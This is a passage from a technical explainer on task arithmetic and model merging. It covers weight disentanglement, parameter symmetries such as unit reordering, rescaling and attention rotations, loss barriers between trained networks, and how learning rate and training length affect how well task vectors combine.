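Linearity and disentanglement can each occur without the other. Close to (1, 1), the two-weight network is almost linear, but it isn't disentangled, because changing either weight changes the output for every nonzero input. A network that computes w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ is disentangled but not linear if x₂ is always zero in the first task and x₁ is always zero in the second. A vector that changes only w₁ then has a nonlinear effect on the first task and no effect on the second, however long the vector is.

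To measure how far a real network falls short, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined a disentanglement error for pairs of tasks:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = Σ_t E_x[dist(f(x; θ₀ + λ_tτ_t), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂))]

The error averages dist over each task's inputs and adds the two averages. If dist is 1 when two predicted labels differ and 0 when they agree, each average is the fraction of predictions that the other task's vector changes. The error doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. It is zero for any network at λ₁ = λ₂ = 0, so the important measurement is how far from that point it stays low. For CLIP, the error was low in a modest area around the base and rose once both coefficients went above 1. The low-error area was larger in the linear approximation.

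The first-order formula suggests why linearized fine-tuning helps. In f_lin the effects of different vectors add exactly, which removes the interaction term and leaves only overlap, where a vector acts on another task's inputs. Training in f_lin also recovers most of the accuracy lost to the approximation. However, the finished model still computes with the gradient at θ₀, so it must include the original base, and linearized task vectors are tied to that exact base by construction.

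The overlap also depends on the base's gradients. After one step of gradient descent, a task vector is a weighted sum of the gradients ∇f(x_i; θ₀) for its training inputs x_i. Its first-order effect on another input x′ is then a weighted sum of the products ∇f(x_i; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), which make up the neural tangent kernel. If the products between two tasks' inputs are small, each task's vector has little effect on the other task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found some of this structure in CLIP. When they decomposed the kernel into component functions, the ones used for a satellite-image task were much stronger on satellite images than on pictures of cars.

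They then repeated the addition experiment with randomly initialized networks in place of pretrained ones. Fine-tuned on one task at a time, ViT-B/32 averaged 48.5 percent. After the task vectors were added together, it scored 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained network. The linear approximation also failed, scoring 27.8 percent on single tasks and 3.8 percent after addition. Training from scratch presumably moves the weights a long way, which might alone explain the first failure. It cannot explain the second, because effects in the linear approximation add exactly at any distance from the base, so the problem there must have been overlap between tasks. Sharing a base, as all these vectors did, is therefore not enough, and pretraining must first separate the tasks to some degree.

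CLIP's separation might have come from its training on images with captions. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, also found regions of low disentanglement error in image models with other kinds of pretraining. Disentanglement was strongest in CLIP and weaker in MAE and DINO, which were pretrained without labels or captions. Their addition results are harder to interpret because every task had its own classification layer, trained beforehand on the frozen base, and the best λ was at most 0.15. For DINO the best λ was zero, which leaves the base unchanged. For a CLIP model, the classification layers alone gave 86.3 percent, and adding the task vectors raised this to 89.8.

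*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead authors with the Muon study, offers a possible mechanism. It shows that, to first order, disentanglement means τ_j·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x from the other task, and proves that this holds if the base uses separate internal features for the two tasks. The paper acknowledges that real models rarely satisfy this in full, but cites near-orthogonal columns in CLIP's weight matrices as a clue that it holds in part. This is weak evidence by itself, since the columns of a large random matrix are also nearly orthogonal, and random networks were the ones that failed.

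### What has been proved for a small transformer

All of these arguments rely on the linear approximation at some point. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, avoid it by studying a much simpler case, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task has one pattern μ, and an input's label depends on whether μ or −μ appears more often among its tokens. The relation between two tasks is then a single number, α = μ₁·μ₂, which is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated tasks and negative for contradictory ones.

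They add the first task's vector in full and the second's with coefficient λ. The resulting model performs both tasks well if α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant. Aligned tasks need less of the second vector because the first already helps with the second task. The error bound for the first task also grows by |λ|β, so λ can't be too large. If the tasks contradict each other, no λ lets the model perform both well. The model can forget the second task while keeping the first if the tasks are unrelated and λ ≤ 0, within the same limit on size. It can also do so for contradictory tasks over a range of negative λ. For closely aligned tasks, there is no guarantee that this works.

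A third theorem covers a new task whose pattern is partly a mixture of known, mutually orthogonal patterns. Let γ_i be the share of task i's pattern in the new one. Addition succeeds when, for some c between 0 and 1, Σλ_iγ_i and Σλ_iγ_i² are both at least 1 + c and every |λ_i|β is at most c. This gives a theoretical basis for using addition to produce a model for a task that nobody trained on, as the analogies try to do, though in a far simpler setting.

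Li and colleagues checked the first two results on a larger image model that classified digits as odd or even. They coloured the digits to make two versions of the task agree or conflict. The best sum of the two task vectors scored 91.8 and 88.4 percent on the two tasks when the versions were unrelated, but only 79.5 and 62.5 percent when they were contradictory. In the unrelated case, subtracting the second vector reduced accuracy on its task to 50.3 percent, about the level of guessing, and left accuracy on the other at 95.0 percent.

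These theorems are more about how tasks relate to each other than about the base. In the proofs, the "pretrained" model is a set of small random weights. Addition works there, though it fails in other random networks, because the inputs already separate the tasks, with orthogonal patterns for unrelated ones. Photographs of cars and traffic signs aren't separated this neatly, so the network has to learn to separate them.

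### Which updates survive merging

If a task vector's effect depends on the base's gradients, it may also depend on how much knowledge the base already contains. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models in *Will it Merge?*. Most of their updates were LoRA adapters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns a change BA, where B and A are two much thinner matrices. The product BA is a task vector for that matrix. They scored each update's mergeability as its average performance on its own task after merging with randomly chosen other updates.

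The first experiment used PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, in multiple-choice form with eight options. Rahamim and colleagues set aside the 1,107 of 1,931 questions that Llama-3.2-3B already answered correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, and in 639 cases the model then answered correctly. They merged each of these adapters with 50 others at a time using KnOTS, which first expresses the adapters in a common set of directions. Some adapters still gave the right answer after nearly every merge and others after almost none, a wider spread than chance would produce.

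The best predictor of how well an update survived was the gap between the probability of the base's most probable answer and that of the correct one. The smaller the gap, the better the update tended to survive. The update's length predicted little. Its average ranged only from 14.7 to 15.3 across the score groups, and its rank correlation with the score was 0.10.

A simple calculation makes both findings plausible. Suppose merging preserves some fraction of an update's effect. One adapter moves the right answer from 0.05 behind its strongest rival to 0.35 ahead, and another moves it from 0.30 behind to 0.10 ahead. Both changes are 0.40, but the first answer stays correct if more than an eighth of the change survives, while the second needs more than three quarters. Rahamim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it also fits their finding that the most mergeable updates had raised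 the probability of the right answer the most.

The second experiment used Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection of adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct. It covered the 81 tasks on which the adapted model reached at least 99 percent accuracy, and merged each adapter with ten others. Again, updates survived merging better on tasks that the base already did well. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the score is accuracy after merging. If the base alone gets 80 percent on a task, the merged model could score about 80 percent even if merging had destroyed the update. This problem mostly doesn't affect the PopQA result, since the base had answered every one of those questions wrong.

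Length mattered somewhat more in the second experiment, where the least mergeable group had an average length of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the others. This also helps reconcile the study with the damage that Yoshida and colleagues found from one overlong vector. The PopQA adapters all came from the same training recipe and were almost equally long, so their lengths could predict little.

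The main PopQA pattern also appeared with a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B, and with full fine-tuning instead of adapters. It disappeared when Rahamim and colleagues merged the Qwen adapters by plain averaging, possibly because almost all the scores were then 0 or 1.

The study describes mergeability as mainly an intrinsic property of the update, because the most mergeable adapters survived equally well whichever others they were merged with. "Intrinsic" here means independent of the other adapters, but not of the base. Every merge used the base that had produced the adapters, and the best predictor of mergeability was a property of that base. The results show that a base's existing knowledge affects which of its updates survive. Since the study didn't move any adapter to a different base, it remains unknown whether an update that survives well on one base would have any useful effect on another.

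## Why can the same vector do something different in a model that computes the same function?

A task vector can have a different effect on a new base model even if that model gives the same output as the old one for every input. This is because neural networks have many parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged but can change what the weight at a given position does.

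### Three networks with one function

Network A has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its input weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU). The output is the sum of the two units' values, each multiplied by its output weight. The first unit has input weights (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1), so for positive inputs their values are x₁ and x₂. The output weights are (1, 1), so the network computes x₁ + x₂.

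Suppose fine-tuning adds (2, 0) to the output weights and doesn't change the input weights. The output weights become (3, 1), and the network computes 3x₁ + x₂.

Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Its first unit has the value x₂ and its second x₁, so with output weights (1, 1) it also computes x₁ + x₂. Adding (2, 0) to B's output weights triples the contribution of its first unit, so the result is x₁ + 3x₂. To get 3x₁ + x₂ from B, one has to add (0, 2).

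A third network keeps A's order but rescales the first unit, with an input weight of 10 and an output weight of 0.1. Since 0.1 × 10x₁ = x₁, the function is the same again. Adding 2 to the output weight makes it 2.1, so the network computes 21x₁ + x₂.

| Network | Output weights | Function | After adding (2, 0) | Vector that gives 3x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | 3x₁ + x₂ | (2, 0) |
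| B (A with units swapped) | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ | (0, 2) |
| A with first unit rescaled | (0.1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | 21x₁ + x₂ | (0.2, 0) |

The two failures are different in kind. On the rescaled network the vector acts on the right input, only ten times too strongly, and a scaling coefficient of λ = 0.1 would fix it. No value of λ helps on B, where the vector acts on the wrong input. (With many units, each rescaled by a different factor, a single λ would no longer be enough for rescaling either.)

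The three networks give the same output for every input, yet adding the same vector changes each one differently. The vector's effect therefore depends on the base's coordinates, including their scale, as well as on the function the base computes. This refutes the strict form of the self-contained reading. It doesn't support the exact-base reading, because B and the rescaled network each have a converted vector that works perfectly.

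### Reordering and rescaling in general

The swap in B works for any layer whose nonlinearity σ treats each unit separately. Let the layer compute σ(Wx + b), where b is a list of constants called biases, and let the next layer multiply the result by W_next. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column, so multiplying by it reorders a list, and its transpose Pᵀ restores the original order. Reordering before or after σ makes no difference. Therefore

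W_next σ(Wx + b) = W_next PᵀP σ(Wx + b) = (W_next Pᵀ) σ(PWx + Pb)

and the weights W′ = PW, b′ = Pb and W′_next = W_next Pᵀ give the same function as the originals.

The units in a layer of n units can be ordered in n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 ways. That is about 3.6 million orderings for ten units and more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 512. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number for a network with three layers of 512 units at about 10³⁴⁹⁸. Training doesn't favor any particular ordering, so the one a model ends up with depends on the random seed.

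Rescaling also requires that σ(cu) = cσ(u) for every positive c. ReLU has this property, so multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by c and dividing its output weights by c leaves the function unchanged. Smoother nonlinearities such as GELU, which many transformers use, don't have it. The two-weight network from the earlier sections has no nonlinearity, so c can also be negative, which is why (1, 1), (1.25, 0.8) and (−1, −1) all compute the same function.

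All these symmetries are linear operations on the list of weights. If T is one of them, then for any base θ and task vector τ

f(x; Tθ + Tτ) = f(x; θ + τ)

f(x; Tθ + τ) = f(x; θ + T⁻¹τ)

The first line shows that a vector converted by T does on the converted base exactly what the original did on the original base. The second line shows that adding the unconverted vector to the converted base has the same effect as adding T⁻¹τ, rather than τ, to the original base. For example, adding (2, 0) to B has the same effect as adding (0, 2) to A, and adding it to the rescaled network has the same effect as adding (20, 0) to A. Both lines are exact, so making the vector shorter doesn't remove the problem.

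In a wide layer, a random reordering scatters the entries of τ, so T⁻¹τ is likely to be nearly orthogonal to τ. Adding a task vector to a reordered copy of its base may therefore have little more effect than adding a random vector, which did little in the experiments of Ilharco and colleagues.

### Rotations in attention layers

Transformers, the architecture of CLIP's larger image models and of current language models, alternate feed-forward layers like the one above with attention layers. An attention layer has several heads, each of which determines how strongly every token (a piece of text or of an image) draws on every other. If x and y are the activations of two tokens, written as rows, a head scores the pair by

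(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

where W_Q is the query matrix and W_K the key matrix. Only their product matters. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, use this to replace W_Q by W_Q R and W_K by W_K R, where R is any rotation. Since RRᵀ is the identity, R drops out of the product. The same works for the value and output matrices, which determine what a head passes on. Feed-forward layers allow no such freedom, because a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately between the two matrices, and rotating before it isn't the same as rotating after it.

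A rotation can give a task vector a different kind of effect. Suppose W_Q and W_K are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that the score is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, and fine-tuning adds 2 to the top-left entry of W_Q. The score becomes 3x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. Rotating both original matrices by a quarter turn doesn't change the original score, but adding 2 to the same entry now gives x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + 2x₁y₂ (or −2x₁y₂ for a turn the other way). The vector that strengthened the match between the two tokens' first coordinates now compares the first coordinate of one token with the second coordinate of the other.

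The full set of symmetries is larger. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), multiplying a head's query weights by any invertible matrix leaves the function unchanged if the key weights are multiplied by its inverse. The same holds for the value and output weights, with a separate matrix. Reordering the heads also preserves the function. But mixing units from different heads changes it, as Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) show in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, where they call this mistake "head contamination".

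Design details narrow the choice in newer language models. Many encode word order by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that this restricts which rotations R are allowed but still permits rescaling. In other designs, several query heads share one key and value head. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, if the weight matrices have full rank, the heads in such a group must also share their invertible matrices.

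Another rotation affects the whole model. Every layer of a transformer reads from a shared vector of activations, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, build on earlier work showing that one can rotate the entire stream without changing what the model computes, if every matrix connected to it is rotated to match. The normalization between layers doesn't interfere because, in its simplest form, it only rescales the vector according to its length, which a rotation preserves.

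Same-function copies also occur in practice. Kim notes that some common compression methods rescale pairs of weight matrices or rotate the residual stream before removing anything. A task vector made for the original release could therefore fail on a copy prepared this way, even though both give identical answers. Without such deliberate changes, differences in scale between the paired matrices seem mild. In eight public models that Kim examined, balancing the matrices took factors between 0.837 and 1.077, compared with the factor of 10 in the example.

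### Would training find the converted vector?

Fine-tuning network B directly with plain gradient descent, on the same data in the same order, would produce exactly the converted vector. Reordering or rotating the weights transforms the gradient in the same way, so each training step on the new base is the converted version of the corresponding step on the old one.

Rescaling breaks this correspondence. In the network with the rescaled first unit, that unit's value is ten times as large, so the gradient for its output weight is also ten times as large. But the converted vector changes that weight by only a tenth as much. A single step therefore moves the coefficient of x₁ a hundred times as far through the output weight as it would in A, and a hundredth as far through the input weight. Kim derives the general rule that scaling by c multiplies the two contributions by c² and 1/c². Adam adjusts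 each weight separately, so it preserves the correspondence under reorderings but not, in general, under rotations. Two base models that compute the same function can therefore yield task vectors that aren't converted versions of each other and that have different effects.

Kim shows how large such differences can be with ELECTRA, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. Kim rescaled its attention heads without changing any prediction, then used the size of the gradients to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. Four of the 22 heads differed between the two versions. One version kept an accuracy of 94.84 percent, while the other fell to 50.92 percent, about the level of guessing. This was the largest gap among 14 such tests, and it concerns pruning, not task arithmetic, but it supports the point that a quantity attached to individual weights needn't be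 a property of the function.

### What stays the same when the coordinates turn

The change that fine-tuning causes in a model's activations is easier to separate from the coordinates. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, give a short argument for this. They run a source model on a set of inputs before and after fine-tuning and collect its activations at one point in the network in two matrices, S_base and S_ft. They also find the matrix Q that best aligns S_base with the activations of a target model, allowing only rotations and reflections when the two have equal width. The aligned change is

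D = (S_ft − S_base)Q

Now rotate the source's hidden coordinates by a matrix O. The activations become S_base O and S_ft O. The best alignment becomes OᵀQ, because (S_base O)(OᵀQ) = S_base Q, as before. The aligned change is then

(S_ft O − S_base O)OᵀQ = (S_ft − S_base)Q = D

so O has dropped out. The source's weight change, by contrast, does depend on O, because the weights connected to these activations have to turn with them.

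Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations for some input from (1, 2) to (3, 2), a change of (2, 0). If the base model's two coordinates are swapped, the activations move from (2, 1) to (2, 3), a change of (0, 2). Swapping the coordinates back to align the swapped base with the original turns (0, 2) into (2, 0).

The comparison is between an *aligned* activation change and an *unaligned* weight change, but a weight change converted by the right T would be just as independent of the coordinates. Rinaldi and colleagues acknowledge that finding this T is the hard part. The advantage of activations is partly convenience, because both models can process the same inputs, which gives matching rows to align. The argument also applies only to rotations and reflections (including reorderings), since Q can't undo a tenfold stretch of one coordinate. S_base is still required, so the result no longer depends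 on the base's coordinates but does depend on the base.

Geometry has a well-known version of this problem. Arrows drawn on the ground in Quito and Oslo lie in different planes because the earth is curved, so we can say whether they point the same way only after choosing a rule for carrying one to the other. One rule keeps the compass bearing fixed. Another moves the arrow along the shortest route and keeps its angle to that route constant. The two rules generally give different results. Adding a task vector unchanged to another base also follows a rule, that every entry stays the same, but this is easy to overlook because weights come as a list of numbers.

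*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats all versions of a transformer that differ only by symmetry as one point in a smaller space. It describes the order of the heads as a "reference-frame freedom". A and B are the same point in such a space. The vector (2, 0) at A and the vector (0, 2) at B are the same direction from that point, while (2, 0) at B is a different direction. Two separately pretrained models will usually remain different points even after accounting for every symmetry, so carrying a vector between them needs a rule that symmetry alone doesn't supply.

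### How much of the gap between trained models is symmetry?

Models fine-tuned from one base start with the same coordinates, and short fine-tuning probably changes them little. There is no reason to expect models trained from different random starting points to share coordinates. If these models differ mostly by a symmetry, finding the right T might be enough to convert a task vector from one to another. The evidence on whether they do comes mainly from loss barriers.

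In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that, if a network is wide enough, the units of most solutions found by ordinary training can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They set rescaling aside because training tends to balance the sizes of the weights, whereas it is equally likely to produce any ordering of the units.

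Entezari and colleagues could not search every ordering, so they tested the idea indirectly on more than 3,000 trained networks. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between randomly shuffled copies of a single network, and the two behaved similarly as width, depth and dataset varied. Reordering the neurons can always remove the barrier between shuffled copies, so the similarity gives the idea some support, but barriers can have similar sizes for different reasons. Their proof covers only a wide network with one hidden layer, before any training.

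Ainsworth and colleagues then looked for the orderings. One of their three methods pairs units whose activations are most alike on the training data. Another, weight matching, uses no data. It chooses the reordering that makes the two lists of weights most similar, measured by multiplying them entry by entry and summing the results. For the input weights of A and B, this sum is 0 before swapping B's units and 2 after, so the method swaps them. Finding the best reordering for all layers together is computationally intractable in general, so they improve one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, which takes seconds to minutes. The third method trains the reordering to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two models. It gave the best results but took much more computation.

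All three methods removed the barrier between small networks trained on handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it between very wide residual networks (ResNets, a standard image architecture) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On ImageNet the barrier shrank by 67 percent. Barriers also remained between narrow networks and between networks early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues stress that failing to find a suitable ordering doesn't prove that none exists, but they also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. Ordinary training doesn't produce such solutions, so whether reordering can remove the barrier seems to depend on the training method as well as the architecture.

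Later work qualified the picture of a single shared basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* points out that the evidence concerns pairs. There may be a good ordering for any two networks, but each network may not have one ordering that suits all the others at once, which a common coordinate system for many bases would need. In the paper's tests with three networks, barriers fell as the networks became wider. It also found that a single reordering can align two networks at matching steps throughout their training, so coordinates may stay fairly stable once training has settled them. For networks with one hidden layer, Zhan, Li and Wu show in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* that the barrier left after reordering follows a double descent as width increases, falling, rising and falling again.

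Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, instead built networks without the symmetries to see whether the barriers would go away. They fixed some of each unit's weights at random values, in a different pattern for every unit, and trained only the rest. All networks of a given design shared the same fixed weights. For ResNets eight times the usual width, the barrier at the midpoint was 2.640 between ordinary networks, 0.509 after Git Re-Basin aligned them, and 0.031 between the modified networks without alignment. At normal width, the figures were 3.287, 2.041 and 0.934.

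This comes closer to testing the cause, but Lim and colleagues caution that Git Re-Basin may have missed the best orderings, symmetries other than reordering may matter, or the modified networks may interpolate well for some unrelated reason. The fixed weights were also much larger than typical trained ones, so in a sense every network shared part of a base. Still, the networks were often about as far apart as ordinary ones, so they did not simply end up close together.

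Lim and colleagues also tried a second design, which breaks the symmetries with a special nonlinearity. It lowered the barrier for the wide ResNets only to 1.492, even though they proved that this nonlinearity allows neither reordering nor rescaling. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why breaking exact symmetries may not be enough. A unit that can't use a certain pixel may still be able to infer its brightness from neighbouring pixels that vary with it. Two units can then swap roles on the data the network encounters, though not on every possible input. In their theory, units keep their roles when a swap would require much larger weights, and large fixed weights that differ from unit to unit make the required increase greater. Coordinates can therefore be ambiguous in practice even where no exact symmetry exists.

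For transformers, reordering alone was not enough. Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers (ViTs) and small GPT-2-style language models from different random starts, then learned the alignment that gave the lowest loss between each pair. One version of the alignment could only reorder the residual stream, while the other could rotate it.

| Alignment | Barrier, ViT on CIFAR-10 | Barrier, ViT on CIFAR-100 | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
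|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Symmetry therefore accounts for the whole barrier between these vision models and about nine tenths of it between the language models. The rotations that weight matching found had angles spread almost evenly around the circle, which suggests that the residual streams of two separately trained models sit at a nearly arbitrary angle to each other. However, all the models had only six layers, and each pair had trained on the same data, whereas pretrained models from different laboratories usually also differ in their data.

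A barrier of zero doesn't guarantee that two models share coordinates, either. On the straight line from A to B, the input weights of the two units are (1−α, α) and (α, 1−α). For positive inputs, the units' values always add up to x₁ + x₂, so there is no barrier. Yet adding (2, 0) to the output weights gives 3x₁ + x₂ at A, 2x₁ + 2x₂ halfway and x₁ + 3x₂ at B. Weight matching compares the weights themselves, so it would still swap B's units. The fine-tuned task depends on which unit is which, but the original task doesn't, so swapping the units wouldn't help a method that only lowers the loss between the two networks.

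## When are models fine-tuned from one base linearly connected, and does arithmetic need it?

Models fine-tuned from the same base don't need to be aligned before they are averaged, but fine-tuning can still leave a loss barrier between them. Whether it does depends on how much training they shared and how their separate training went.

### Splitting one training run

Frankle and colleagues trained an image network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random ordering and random alterations of the images. In task arithmetic terms, the network at step k is the base, and the later change in each copy's weights is a task vector. Averaging the finished copies is therefore the same as adding two vectors for the same task to the base with λ = ½.

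At k = 0, the copies share only their random initial weights. Error on the line between the trained copies then rose to the level of guessing in every network except LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, where it rose by less than one percentage point. The barrier was lower when the copies split later, and with a late enough split it vanished in all five networks.

| Network | Images | Split after which the barrier is gone | Share of training |
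|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0 steps | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed a later split, and Inception-v3 had a barrier at every k tested.

The result depends on the point the network had reached when it split, not on the shorter time that a later split leaves the copies to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues checked this by giving the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run whatever the value of k, and the barriers were the same as before.

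Identical starting weights are therefore not enough for connectivity. This fits Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' finding that adding task vectors failed in randomly initialized networks, which also shared their starting weights.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Neyshabur and colleagues asked the same question about fine-tuning on new data. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays and on three image sets showing the same 345 kinds of object as photographs, clip art or quick drawings. Two models fine-tuned from the pretrained weights on the same data had no barrier between them, and some points on the line between them did slightly better than either model. For the photographs, test error averaged 21.1 percent across the region containing both models and typically differed from that average by less than 0.4 percentage points.

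Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers. Giving both models of a pair the same random weights made the barriers only slightly lower.

Distance seems to be part of the reason, since two clip-art models trained from random starts were 822 units apart, while two that started from the pretrained weights were only 178 apart. It can't be the whole reason, because the distances for the X-ray models were much closer to each other, at 255 and 200, and again only the pair from random starts had a barrier.

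Neyshabur and colleagues also interpolated linearly between models fine-tuned on different kinds of picture. Performance rose at the midpoint, so they suggested that all the fine-tuned models shared one basin. This experiment is closer to ordinary task arithmetic than the splitting experiment, although its tasks had the same categories and differed only in picture style.

To find how early in pretraining the shared basin begins, they fine-tuned from checkpoints saved along the way. Final accuracy on the drawings stopped improving from about epoch 10 of pretraining, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60. They took such a plateau as a sign that pretraining had entered its final basin. This inference is based on accuracy, which can level off for other reasons, rather than on measured barriers between the checkpoints. The split at epoch 18 in the table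 is more direct evidence for the same kind of network and the same images, though the two studies differed in some details of network and training.

### Separate basins from one base

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that fine-tuning models from the same pretrained base doesn't guarantee that they end up in the same basin. They studied models fine-tuned from BERT, a 2018 language model, on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Within each task, only the random seed varied.

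They grouped the models by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models, a measure that also detects a bump in the middle of a long dip. On MNLI, 12 of 100 models formed their own cluster, separated from the rest by barriers.

The two clusters had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, 84.4 percent for the large one and 83.9 for the small one. They differed on a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog". A model that only checks for shared words will wrongly conclude that the second sentence follows from the first. The large cluster got 30.1 percent of such cases right and the small one 9.6 percent. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the large cluster used syntax to some extent and the small one treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

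The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. The 100 QQP models also formed two clusters, but their average scores on reordered questions were 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100, and performance on ordinary questions predicted a model's cluster better. Juneja and colleagues therefore allow that word order may be the wrong description of the difference. On CoLA, a single model out of 48 accounted for all the large barriers. It did better than the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but this can't establish a pattern because it is only one model.

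Longer training didn't bring the QQP clusters together. Models well inside either cluster moved further in, though models near the border sometimes drifted into the larger one. Reordering the units with the matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues didn't bring the clusters together either, because the method left every unit in place.

Two models from different MNLI clusters share a base and training data, yet adding half of each model's task vector to the base would probably give a model that is worse at MNLI than either. Juneja and colleagues suggest that such barriers may explain why averaging fine-tuned models works less well for text classifiers than for image models.

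The MNLI and QQP models didn't share all their starting weights, because BERT has no output layer for these tasks and each run added one with its own random values. When Juneja and colleagues trained this layer first and the whole network afterwards, the barriers shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. Different output layers may therefore have sent the runs in different directions. They can't explain the CoLA outlier, though, because those runs differed only in the order of the data. Ilharco and colleagues avoided the problem in their CLIP experiments by keeping the classification layer fixed.

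The choice of base also matters. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Models fine-tuned from it on MNLI showed no clear clusters, though some pairs still had barriers of similar size between them.

### Learning rate

Fine-tuning at a high learning rate takes larger steps, which might carry two models out of a basin they would otherwise share. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding task vectors works less well after fine-tuning at a high rate. But Zhang, Theus and colleagues found that raising the rate can help, up to a point (*How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, 2025).

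They trained image networks from scratch, averaged pairs trained with the same settings, and compared the average with the single models. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the median gain from averaging was 1.2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.2 and 0.2 points at a rate of 0.01, although single models scored about 75 percent at both rates. Averaging failed when the learning rate was too high.

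The best rate also depended on the batch size, the number of examples behind each step. With batches of 16, a higher rate reduced the gain, and with batches of 128 or 256 it increased it. The results lined up much better when Zhang and colleagues plotted them against

η / (B(1 − μ))

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and μ the momentum, which sets how much of the previous steps carries over into the next one. This quantity measures roughly how much randomness there is in the path of training. A rate of 0.1 with batches of 128 has the same value as a rate of 0.0125 with batches of 16. As the value grew, the gain from averaging first rose and then fell.

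Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for task vectors from CLIP. A moderately high level of randomness made the vectors easier to combine, but less compatible with vectors from runs at a different level. Yoshida and colleagues found that addition worked less well when they raised the learning rate for a single task. The two results may be consistent, because a mismatch between the vectors may do more harm than a high rate that they all share. The decline that Ilharco and colleagues saw could also have occurred above the level of randomness that works best.

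### Training length

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) found that longer fine-tuning can make a model worse for merging, even though it usually makes the model better at its own task. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on the usual eight image tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps. The separate models averaged 88.4 percent accuracy at 256 steps and 90.0 percent at 2,048, but adding their task vectors gave about 3 points higher accuracy at 256 steps than at 2,048.

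The effect was larger for T5-base on seven language tasks. As training increased from 256 to 2,048 steps, the separate models improved from 78.2 to 81.9 percent, but the model made by adding their vectors got 3.7 points worse. Larger T5 models, with up to 3 billion weights, also did best at an intermediate training length, and long training hurt LoRA adapters more than fully fine-tuned models. Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to the last part of training, when models mostly memorize a few difficult examples. Merged models tended to get those examples wrong.

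Plain averaging was the exception. Its accuracy on the language tasks rose to 65.2 percent at 1,024 steps and stayed there, though it was worse than the other methods overall. This is possibly because averaging seven models scales each vector to a seventh of its length, so it may benefit when long training makes the vectors longer.

Newer language models don't follow the same pattern. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (July 2026) tested merges of adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety on three Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. It reports that plain averaging worked best with undertrained adapters, while TIES, which drops small entries and entries whose sign disagrees with the majority, worked best with overtrained ones. Horoi and colleagues found the reverse for both methods. The two studies agree only on simple addition, which worked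 best at an intermediate training length in each.

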